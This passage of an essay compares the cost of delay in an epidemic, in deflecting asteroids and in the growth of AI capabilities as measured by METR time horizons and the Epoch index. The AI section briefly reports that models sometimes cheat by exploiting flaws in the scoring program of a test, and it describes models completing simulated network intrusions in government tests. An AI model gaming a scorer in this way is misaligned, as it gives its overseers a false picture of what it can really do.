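The discussion so far has assumed that the threat is real. Early in an outbreak, officials may not know whether a new disease will spread widely or die out. If they order a lockdown for an outbreak that would have died out anyway, people endure its harms for no benefit.

Suppose the threat has a probability p of being real, and that officials will find out for certain in k days. Let L be the harm if it is real and they act now, and let C be the cost of imposing restrictions during those k days if it isn't. If they wait and the threat is real, the harm grows to L × exp(rk), so waiting adds L × (exp(rk) − 1). If they act now and the threat isn't real, they waste C. Waiting therefore pays only if

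(1 − p) × C > p × L × (exp(rk) − 1).

The left side is the expected cost of a needless response, and the right side is the expected extra harm from waiting.

With Knock and colleagues' estimates for England, L is 25,600 deaths and waiting a week adds 23,000. If the threat has a 50 per cent chance of being real, waiting is better only if a needless week of restrictions does more harm than 23,000 deaths. If the chance is 10 per cent, that threshold falls to about 2,600 deaths.

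Comparing restrictions with deaths requires putting a value on both. Suppose, using round numbers for illustration, that a needless week of lockdown costs £10 billion and society is willing to spend £2 million to prevent a death. The needless week is then as bad as 5,000 deaths. On these figures, waiting is better below 18 per cent, so it is the right choice at 10 per cent but not at 50.

The table shows the same calculation for faster and slower outbreaks, with L kept at 25,600. The middle row uses the doubling time implied by Knock and colleagues' estimates.

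| Doubling time | Cost of a needless week above which waiting pays, if p is 50% | The same, if p is 10% | Probability above which to act now, if a needless week is as bad as 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 103,000 deaths | 11,500 deaths | 5% |
| 7.6 days | 23,000 deaths | 2,600 deaths | 18% |
| 20 days | 7,000 deaths | 780 deaths | 42% |

If a threat doubles every three days, officials should act on a 5% chance that it is real. If it doubles every 20 days, they can reasonably wait a week unless that chance is close to 50% or higher.

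Restrictions can also cause deaths. Xin and colleagues cite an estimate of 1,800 excess deaths from other diseases in Hong Kong in 2020, perhaps because people put off going to hospital. Since the virus killed only 181 people there that year, this may be close to the number of deaths a needless response would cause. In a population the size of England's, it would be about 270 deaths a week, well below the thresholds in the table. New Zealand, under a similar policy, had fewer deaths than expected that year. The case for waiting therefore rests mostly on damage to livelihoods, schooling and ordinary life, which is much harder to convert into deaths.

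If the people saved by an early response would have died in a later wave anyway, waiting does less harm than the rule implies. If this were true of half of the 23,000, the dividing line would rise from 18 to 30 per cent. But the rule also assumes that an early and a late response to a real threat cost the same. Arnold and colleagues estimate that starting a week late made England's lockdown 34 days longer. At £10 billion a week, those extra days are as bad as about 24,000 more deaths, and including the extra days lowers the dividing line from 18 to about 10 per cent.

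Waiting for information makes sense only if the information will arrive during the wait. British hospital data lagged infections by ten days, so waiting a week in March 2020 could reveal little about infections that happened during that week. If officials learn nothing while they wait, they face the same decision with a larger outbreak.

By the middle of that month, there was little doubt that the threat was real. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry says it was clear by 13 March that there were several times as many cases as officials had thought and that hospitals risked being overwhelmed. When a threat is almost 100 per cent likely to be real, acting at once is better under the rule for any plausible cost of a needless response.

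A month before the lockdown, waiting was much easier to defend, because it was less certain that the virus would spread widely in Britain and a week's delay would have led to fewer additional deaths. If we extend Arnold and colleagues' figures backwards, responding four weeks before the actual dates would have prevented only about 600 more deaths than responding three weeks before.

The same calculation supports taking cheaper measures much sooner. Expanding testing costs far less than closing the country, so it is worth doing even when the threat is unlikely. It also helps governments find out sooner whether the threat is real. According to the Inquiry, the UK had so little testing capacity in early 2020 that decision makers didn't realise how far the virus had already spread.

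## What delay costs when the date of the harm is fixed

Waiting for better information usually does much less harm with an asteroid than in an outbreak, but the push needed to deflect the asteroid still grows as the impact approaches. How fast it grows can be calculated from orbital mechanics.

### How a small push becomes a large miss

An asteroid whose orbit crosses the Earth's will hit only if both reach the crossing at the same time. The Earth moves its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives a few minutes early or late can miss. The easiest way to change its arrival time is to push it along its orbit years beforehand, for example by crashing a spacecraft into it. The *delta-v* is the change in velocity needed to make the asteroid miss.

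Hibberd and Eubanks (2025), in *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4*, derive the relation between delta-v and lead time for any orbit. It is simplest for a circular one. Suppose the asteroid moves at speed V and a push in its direction of travel adds a small speed Δv. Its energy per kilogram rises by V × Δv. An orbit with more energy is larger, and here the radius grows by a fraction 2Δv/V. The time taken to complete an orbit is proportional to the radius to the power 3/2, so it grows by a fraction 3/2 × 2Δv/V, or 3Δv/V. Over a lead time t the asteroid would have travelled a distance V × t, so it falls behind by V × t × 3Δv/V. This gives the rule

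shift along the orbit = 3 × Δv × t.

A forward push moves the asteroid to a wider orbit that takes longer to complete, so it arrives late. An equal backward push makes it arrive early by the same amount. Without the Sun's gravity, the shift in position would be only Δv × t.

Shifting an asteroid by the Earth's radius, 6,371 km, takes a change in velocity of about 0.7 cm/s with a lead time of ten years, and 7 cm/s with one year.

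The real figures are somewhat higher, partly because the Earth's gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise narrowly miss. For Apophis, this makes the Earth equivalent to a target 27,600 km across, more than twice its true width, according to *Threat Mitigation*, a 2006 deflection mission proposal by Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues. The angle of approach also matters, and *Parameter-space study of kinetic-impactor mission design* (2017) corrects for it by counting only part of the shift along the orbit. Neither correction depends on the lead time, so neither affects how fast the delta-v rises with delay.

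The mass of the spacecraft rises in proportion to the delta-v. Hibberd and Eubanks calculated that a spacecraft of tens to hundreds of kilograms could shift 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that weighs roughly 290,000 tonnes, by 1,000 km in about four years. They assumed that rock thrown out of the crater would triple the push, in line with the results of DART, the NASA spacecraft that deflected the asteroid Dimorphos in 2022.

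The rule is unreliable for lead times shorter than about one orbit. Just after a forward push, the asteroid is ahead of where it would have been, and on a circular orbit it takes about a fifth of an orbit to fall behind. Vasile and Colombo (2011), in *Optimal Impact Strategies for Asteroid Deflection*, found that a sideways push works better than a push along the orbit when the lead time is short enough, though the threshold is different for each asteroid. But the effect of a sideways push doesn't build up, because after each full orbit the asteroid is back where it would have been without the push.

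Even at longer lead times, the factor of three is only approximate. *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (Lubin, Hughes and colleagues, 2016) compares it with simulations that include the gravity of the Sun and the Earth, and reports that in some cases it "fails badly".

When only weeks remain, the Sun's gravity has little time to magnify the push, so the shift is close to Δv × t. The required Δv is then about three times what the rule gives, but it is still inversely proportional to the lead time.

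### Comparing a day's delay

If the delta-v is inversely proportional to the lead time, a day's delay raises it by a fraction of about one divided by the lead time in days. This fraction is the relative cost of a day's delay, measured by the effort needed to prevent the harm rather than by the harm itself. The table compares it with the figure for England's outbreak, leaving out the factor of three for the two shortest lead times.

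| Threat | Delta-v for a miss of one Earth radius | Relative cost of a day's delay | Wait that doubles the effort or the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid ten years away | 0.7 cm/s | 0.03% | 5 years |
| Asteroid one year away | 7 cm/s | 0.3% | 6 months |
| Asteroid one month away | 2.5 m/s | 3% | 15 days |
| Asteroid five days away | 15 m/s | 20% | 2.5 days |
| Uncontrolled COVID-19 in England | – | 21% | 3.6 days |

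In percentage terms, the penalty for a day's delay is nearly 800 times smaller ten years before an asteroid's impact than it was in England in March 2020, and about six times smaller a month before impact. The two penalties are equal about five days before impact, when the asteroid would need a push some 2,000 times as large as it did at ten years. Nobody could realistically provide that, so the penalty for waiting a day is much smaller for any asteroid that people could still deflect than it was in the outbreak.

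The required delta-v doubles each time half of the remaining time passes. A government that has ten years can wait five before the delta-v doubles, but the next doubling takes only two and a half. Scientific American's comparison between orbits and exponential growth is partly right because the delta-v keeps doubling, although the doublings are years apart at first.

If delay raises the deaths from an outbreak by 20 per cent, more people die. The same percentage increase in the delta-v needed to deflect an asteroid does no harm if the planned spacecraft has that much capacity to spare, but otherwise the asteroid may hit.

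### Methods that are more sensitive to delay

A spacecraft can also push an asteroid gently for years. The shift then grows with the square of the time, because the asteroid keeps gaining speed. Lubin and colleagues, who propose pushing asteroids by vaporising their rock with a laser, simulated an asteroid 325 metres across. To move it by two Earth radii, the laser had to push with a force of 2.3 newtons for fifteen years, about 5 newtons for ten years or nearly 20 newtons for five. Halving the time quadruples the force required, so a day's delay increases that force by about twice the percentage it would add to the push needed from a single impact.

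Part of the energy needed to blow an asteroid apart also varies with the inverse square of the time left before impact. In *Don't Forget to Look Up*, Lubin and Cohen (2022) consider an asteroid 10 km across, discovered six months before impact. Overcoming the gravity that holds it together takes energy equivalent to 3.5 megatons of TNT, whenever the explosion happens. The fragments also need enough speed to spread out and miss the Earth. At 75 days before impact, 1 m/s carries them one Earth radius. At one month, they need 5 m/s to travel one Earth diameter.

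The speed the fragments need is inversely proportional to the lead time, and their kinetic energy rises with the square of that speed. With one month of lead time, scattering them takes 4.1 megatons, which brings the total to 7.6 megatons. With 15 days, scattering them takes about 16 megatons and the total is about 20. Gravity matters much less for smaller asteroids. Scattering the fragments of a 1 km asteroid takes about 4.1 kilotons in total at 5 m/s and only 0.2 kilotons at 1 m/s.

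At a month's lead time, each day of delay raises the energy needed for scattering by about 7 per cent. That is twice the increase for a single push, but only a third of the corresponding increase for England's outbreak.

### Keyholes

These calculations assume that people can respond on any day they choose. In practice, some dates matter far more than the days around them.

One reason is a *keyhole*, a small region near the Earth. An asteroid that passes through it will come back and hit the Earth years later. When an asteroid passes close by, the Earth's gravity changes how long the asteroid takes to go round the Sun, by an amount that depends on exactly how close it comes. If its new orbit takes seven-sixths of a year, the asteroid goes round six times while the Earth goes round seven, and both return to the same place after seven years.

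In 2006 astronomers could not rule out that in April 2029 the asteroid Apophis would pass through a keyhole, a region of space about 600 metres wide that would put it on course to hit the Earth in 2036. A mission before the 2029 pass would only have to make Apophis miss the keyhole, while a later one would have to make it miss the Earth. Including the effect of its gravity, the Earth is a target about 46,000 times as wide as the keyhole.

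Schweickart and colleagues estimated that the required change in velocity would be about 5 cm/s after the 2029 approach, but as little as 0.00005 cm/s before 2020, or 100,000 times less. *Threat Characterization*, another analysis of the same danger, put the difference at a factor of at least 20,000.

A deflection in 2027 would have required a delta-v of about 0.0002 cm/s. Waiting from 2020 to 2027 would have raised the required delta-v about fourfold, roughly as the inverse rule predicts if lead time is measured to the keyhole instead of the impact. Waiting until after the 2029 approach would have raised it another 25,000-fold.

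Schweickart and colleagues wanted to use a gravity tractor, a spacecraft that hovers near an asteroid and pulls it with its own gravity. They calculated that a one-tonne tractor could move Apophis far enough in 20 days if it acted before the asteroid reached the keyhole. After that, it would have needed more than 1,300 years at the same rate of pull.

A small keyhole is easy to avoid, but it is hard to tell whether an asteroid is heading for one. Schweickart and colleagues thought a mission to deflect Apophis would have to launch in 2021, and expected that astronomers would still be uncertain of its position by about 30 km. Even if Apophis were on course for the keyhole, astronomers would then calculate the chance of an impact as no more than 1 in 125. A government that waited to be sure would miss its best opportunity to deflect the asteroid.

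Acting early was also risky, because a poorly controlled push could have sent Apophis into one of the other keyholes nearby. No mission was needed, because observations in 2013 ruled out the impact (ScienceAlert, *It's Official*, 2026).

### A decision 27 years before the impact

The asteroid 2011 AG5 shows how a keyhole can bring a decision forward by more than a decade. It was between 100 and 300 metres across, large enough to devastate a country, and by early 2012 astronomers gave it about a 1 in 500 chance of hitting the Earth in 2040. It could do so only if it first passed through a keyhole in 2023.

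Chapman explains that deflecting the asteroid before 2023 would have been fairly simple in theory. A mission launched between 2026 and 2029 would have strained even the largest rockets. The simpler deflection therefore had to happen before 2023, and work on it had to start much earlier.

A spacecraft would have had to strike the asteroid at the beginning of 2021, and so launch at the beginning of 2020. The planners also wanted a gravity tractor in orbit around the asteroid beforehand, to observe the collision and correct the result if necessary. Getting into orbit around the asteroid takes much longer than hitting it, so the tractor would have had to launch in early 2017. It would have taken at least four years to build, so work had to begin in early 2013.

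The asteroid was then so far away and faint that astronomers did not expect an easy view of it until autumn 2013. NASA thought the odds too low to justify planning an expensive mission and preferred to wait for those observations. Chapman and several colleagues looked for a way to observe it sooner, and found that one of the world's largest telescopes might just be able to detect it. In October 2012 Dave Tholen of the University of Hawaii observed the asteroid with the 8-metre Gemini telescope. The new data showed that it would narrowly miss the keyhole and pass no closer to the Earth in 2040 than twice the distance to the Moon.

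Chapman was among those who pressed for early action, and his deadline depends partly on the choice to send a tractor as well as the spacecraft that would strike the asteroid. If that spacecraft also took four years to build, work on it alone could have waited until early 2016, more than two years after the autumn observations. Leaving out the tractor would have allowed three more years of waiting but made the deflection less reliable.

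Starting on time might still have been worthwhile at odds of 1 in 500. Schweickart and colleagues note that Deep Space 1, an earlier NASA probe with suitable engines, cost less than $150 million in 1990s prices. If a tractor cost that much and prevented an impact that nobody could have stopped later, it would have been worth building if the impact was expected to cause more than $75 billion in damage. In early 2013, NASA would have risked much less than the full cost, because it could have cancelled the project after the autumn observations.

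### Waiting to see where 2024 YR4 would go

A survey telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. Within a month, its estimated chance of hitting the Earth on 22 December 2032 had risen above 1 per cent. The estimate peaked at about 3 per cent before further observations ruled out that impact (Deen and Lam, 2026, *2024 YR4*).

The odds of an impact rose because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid could be that day, not because it had become more dangerous. Early observations left a long range of possible positions that included the Earth. As the range shrank, the Earth took up a larger share of it, until the range no longer included the Earth.

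The asteroid could still hit the Moon. In *Observation Timelines for the Potential Lunar Impact of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 orbits consistent with the observations, and 426 of them hit the Moon, a 4.3 per cent chance. They estimated that an impact would release 6.5 megatons of energy and might throw up debris that endangered satellites.

By then the asteroid had faded from view. Its orbit takes four years, and astronomers widely assumed that they would not see it again until 2028. But ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* (2026) reports that a team identified two brief opportunities in February 2026 to observe it with the James Webb Space Telescope, the only instrument sensitive enough. NASA used the resulting images to rule out a lunar impact and predict that the asteroid would pass 21,200 km from the Moon's surface (*New NASA Asteroid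 Observations Eliminate Chance of 2032 Lunar Impact*, 2026).

These observations almost doubled the period over which astronomers had tracked the asteroid, according to NASA's *How NASA's Webb Helped Rule Out Asteroid's Chance of 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026). Its closest distance from the Moon's centre had previously been uncertain by tens of thousands of kilometres. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026) reports a new estimate of 22,900 km, give or take 800 km. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) states that the observations rule out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least 100 years.

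Old photographs can sometimes provide the same information. Deen and Lam searched archived images from 2016 and found faint marks that may be the asteroid. If they are, it will pass 22,001 km from the Moon's centre, give or take 49 km. The Webb result is compatible with this but isn't precise enough to confirm it.

### Launch windows

Waiting did no harm in this case, but it could have if 2024 YR4 had been on course for the Earth. Hibberd and Eubanks found two *launch windows* (periods when a spacecraft can reach its target with the rockets available) for this asteroid before the end of 2032, one from late 2027 through most of 2028 and another from late 2031 through most of 2032. They are four years apart because the asteroid passes near the Earth every four years.

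The lowest-energy missions in the second window would reach the asteroid in October 2032, about ten weeks before the possible impact, or in December, which would be too late. Ten weeks before impact, deflecting the asteroid by one Earth radius takes a delta-v of about 1 m/s. With the four years' lead time of the first window, the rule gives less than 2 cm/s. Missing the first window would therefore raise the required delta-v about sixtyfold. The true increase is probably larger, because Vasile and Colombo found that a push works best at the asteroid's closest point to the Sun, and a spacecraft from the first window would arrive fairly near that point.

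Within the first window, by contrast, a month's delay in reaching the asteroid would raise the delta-v by only about 2 per cent.

The first window would also have come too soon for an orderly response. Deen and Lam argue that observations in 2028 would come too late to prepare a deflection mission. If a spacecraft takes at least four years to build, as Chapman assumed for the gravity tractor, even a team that started on the day of the discovery would have finished after the window closed. Using that window would have required building a spacecraft faster or having one already in storage.

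### A nearly flat cost with steps

When no deadline is close, waiting for more information about an asteroid is usually sensible. With ten years left, a year's delay raises the delta-v needed to deflect it by 11 per cent, and the observations made in that year may show that no mission is needed, as observations eventually did for Apophis, 2011 AG5 and 2024 YR4. England could not wait for information with so little harm in March 2020, because Covid-19 infections were growing exponentially.

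Planners may not know exactly when the deadline for starting work falls, however, because space projects often run late. Suppose a spacecraft is equally likely to be ready on any day of a certain year, and the launch window closes during that year. Each day's delay in starting work then adds about 0.3 percentage points to the chance of missing the window. If missing it makes the impact unavoidable, each day's delay raises the expected harm by about 0.3 per cent of all the harm the asteroid would do. A delay with several years to spare would add almost nothing.

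In an uncontrolled outbreak, every day of delay multiplies the harm by the same factor, so no date stands out. With an asteroid, the effort needed to deflect it barely changes from day to day for years, then jumps by a factor of sixty or 25,000 when a launch window closes or the asteroid passes a keyhole. A government can take months to observe the asteroid between those dates, but it has to work out early when they are and how long a mission takes to build.

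## How fast AI capabilities are compounding

AI capability has no natural unit, so researchers had to choose something to measure to track its growth. The most widely quoted measure is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task an AI model can complete at a given success rate (50 per cent unless otherwise stated). Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Since 2024, the time horizon of the best models has doubled roughly every four months.

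### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers assembled self-contained software and research tasks that take people from one second to 16 hours. A computer can check whether an attempt succeeded.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses experts' estimates. An AI model then attempts each task several times, with software that lets it run code and use other tools.

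Models fail more often on longer tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person a time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the chance is one half, so H is the 50 per cent time horizon. If b is 1, the model's 80 per cent time horizon is a quarter of H.

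The two hours in a two-hour time horizon refer to how long tasks take people. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The model's 50% success rate on tasks of that length is an average, and its chance of success varies from task to task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

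### From three minutes to a working week

The table shows how the time horizon has grown. GPT models come from OpenAI and Claude models from Anthropic.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
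| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one working week |

The first four figures come from *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026), published in January. On 3 March METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent, so the January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are probably somewhat too high. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the time horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling every four and a half months on average.

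The last two rows are less certain. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its spring 2026 task set, because few of those tasks were that long. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, there are too few failures to fit the curve reliably.

On 20 November, METR published a new version with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the figure for GPT-6 Astra from a report in The Information, along with a doubling time of 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, and going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September would be a doubling every four months, although the two figures come from different tasks.

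### Why the doubling times differ

In its original paper, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The January 2026 update gave an estimated doubling time of 89 days, or slightly under three months, over a different period.

The seven-month figure is an average over the whole period since GPT-2, including earlier years when progress was slower, while the 89-day figure uses only models released since 2024. The original paper noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, but it included few recent models. Poleg's chart in *The Task Horizon* shows how the starting date changes the estimate within a single set of METR results, which runs to April 2026. The doubling time is about 188 days over all years and about 129 days, or 4.2 months, since 2023.

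The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. With METR's older task set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. For the January update, METR added longer tasks, removed flawed ones and re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Estimates fell for the older models and rose for the recent ones, which made the trend steeper. GPT-5's estimate, for example, rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes.

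Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly close to four months. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used METR's 80 per cent time horizon to estimate 4.2 months for the period since late 2024. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the same figure. Anthropic reported a doubling "roughly every four months" in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which uses an independent benchmark of machine-learning problems, estimates 4.8 months (95 per cent confidence interval 3.8 to 5.8).

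Four months is a reasonable working figure, because the 89-day estimate covers a short period and predates the March correction, while the seven-month estimate gives heavy weight to models that nobody uses any more.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. If METR's human testers took twice as long on every task as a typical expert would, every time horizon would be double what it should be, but the doubling time would be unchanged. Similarly, missing a constant fraction of COVID-19 cases did not change the measured doubling time.

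In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human task times would affect the trend by varying those times within plausible limits. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two human testers would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler did not test what would happen if METR had given the hardest tasks to its strongest testers, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and could change the doubling time.

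On WeirdML, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 38 hours, three times METR's figure, but the doubling time is similar. METR's follow-up work, which began with *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), also reports similar exponential trends in other domains, though the time horizons themselves differ widely.

Models sometimes cheat by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program instead of doing the task, which causes a different kind of error. METR's reviewers look for such runs and rescore them, and the time horizon of a model that cheats often can vary widely depending on how they rescore its runs. METR did not consider its June 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol robust. More capable models may find more ways to cheat, so this error may not stay constant and could distort the trend in time horizons as well as their level.

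### Hacking tasks

AISI keeps a separate estimate for cybersecurity, based on a narrow set of tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Two models it tested later, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they mark the start of a faster trend.

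AISI also builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets models try to break in. These tests give some idea of what the longer time horizons mean, though they don't produce a doubling time. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on one range, succeeding in six of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months building a harder range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. A typical attempt cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, released earlier the same year, had failed every time. OpenAI had removed the safeguards that stop the public versions from helping with cyberattacks.

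### The same progress as a straight line

On another well-known measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, AI capability is growing linearly rather than exponentially. The research organisation Epoch AI combines 37 benchmarks into a single score, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024.

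Other estimates of the slope are similar. In an analysis that starts slightly earlier, Epoch AI found a gain of about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 before. OpenAI, which calculates its own version of the index, found a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), 16 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier.

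The index can rise in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially, because the index behaves like the logarithm of the time horizon. The logarithm of England's infections also rose in a straight line in early March 2020. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon then doubles every 4.3 months. At 16.4 points it doubles every 3.7 months, and at the old rate of 8 points it doubles every 7.5 months, close to METR's original figure.

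Infections, however, have an undisputed scale. Two thousand infected people are twice as many as one thousand, and about twice as many of them will die. We have no similar way to tell whether a model with a two-hour time horizon is twice as capable as one with a one-hour time horizon. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has equal steps, in the way that each degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat. Without such a scale, "AI is improving exponentially" describes a particular measure and could be false of another.

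Doubling an AI model's time horizon takes more progress at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI models. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may come from the tasks rather than from faster progress in the models.

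### A steeper line at Anthropic

Growth in AI capabilities may have sped up again since late 2025, at least at one company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own capability index was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that progress became about twice as fast, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and it attributes most of the increase to Anthropic's use of its own models in research.

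If the whole industry had sped up this much, Naam's rule would imply a doubling time of about two months. Epoch's index shows no speedup that large for models released by September. The Anthropic data include three internal models that are better than any the public has seen, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, so the public index might show the change later. But Naam points out that Anthropic was also catching up with its competitors for part of the period. METR says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the increase.

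Outsiders can't settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors. Currently, public estimates of how fast the most advanced models are improving depend on what their developers agree to release.

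### Tests and real work

All of these measures favour tasks that a computer can mark. METR's November update included some tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard expected of an employee.

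Naam compares the benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on the benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long. METR expects a gap because its testers lack an employee's background knowledge and so take longer on each task.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If AI capability on real work grew as fast as on benchmarks, it would lag by 20 months at a four-month doubling time, and the cost of delay would be the same in percentage terms. More importantly, Naam claims that capability on real work is growing much more slowly.

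OpenAI's own figures only partly support him. Its coding agents succeeded on 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and on 46 per cent by its November report. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Because 35 per cent on the longer tasks exceeds March's 23 per cent on the shorter ones, the length of task the agents complete at 23 per cent success has more than doubled in eight months or less. That fits a doubling time of four months, but also one nearly twice as long. Naam finds much slower growth at 80 per cent success, the level he uses. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, which could bias the comparison in either direction.

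### Delay counted in doublings

With a doubling time of four months, the time horizon grows by about 0.6 per cent for each day of waiting, which compounds to 4 per cent a week, 19 per cent a month and a factor of eight a year. Liberia's Ebola epidemic grew by about 4 per cent a day, as much as the time horizon grows in a week.

The table gives the same calculation for five of the estimates. The fourth column shows how long the time horizon takes to grow 3.8-fold, as England's COVID-19 cases did in one uncontrolled week. The last column covers the 17.5 months from mid-July 2026 to the start of 2028. All the figures are arithmetic and assume growth continues at a constant rate.

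| Doubling time | One day | One year | Time to grow 3.8-fold | July 2026 to January 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months (software tasks, 2019–2025) | 0.3% | 3.3-fold | 13.5 months | 6-fold |
| 4.7 months (cyber tasks, since late 2024) | 0.5% | 6-fold | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 4 months (working figure) | 0.6% | 8-fold | 7.7 months | 21-fold |
| 3.6 months (November 2026 update) | 0.6% | 10-fold | 7 months | 29-fold |
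| 89 days (software tasks, since 2024) | 0.8% | 17-fold | 5.6 months | 63-fold |

The table shows how much more capable, on one measure, the models will be when a response begins. Unlike the growth factor for England, it can't be used to work out the harm done by a day's delay, because METR's method doesn't measure harm. A time horizon eight times as long doesn't necessarily mean eight times as many deaths or cyberattacks.

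If the time horizon of the best models doubles every four months, it grows negligibly during a response that takes a few days. It grows by 4 to 8 per cent in the one to two weeks that METR needs, at a minimum, to measure a new model. It grows by about 55 per cent in 11 weeks, the time METR spent at Anthropic, and by a factor of 2.4 in five months, the time AISI spent building its hardest cyber range.

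Laws take much longer. Illinois's SB 315, a state law on AI signed in July 2026, requires audits only from 2028. At the four-month rate, the best models' time horizon will by then be about 21 times as long as it was at the signing. The estimates in the table range from 6 to 63 times, so the choice of doubling time matters far more over this period than over a few weeks. If legislators had spent another week on the bill and started the audits a week later, the factor would have been 22 instead of 21. A year's delay would have made it about 165.

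## Does the reasoning from epidemics apply to AI?

A growing time horizon is a reason to hurry only if waiting makes the eventual harm worse or harder to prevent. Several people who work on AI think waiting does, and have used the first weeks of COVID-19 to explain why.

### AI as February 2020

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, wrote *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020) during the pandemic's first wave. It considers a gradual arrival of advanced AI, in which the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This seems safer than a sudden arrival because governments could learn from weaker systems, notice warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem.

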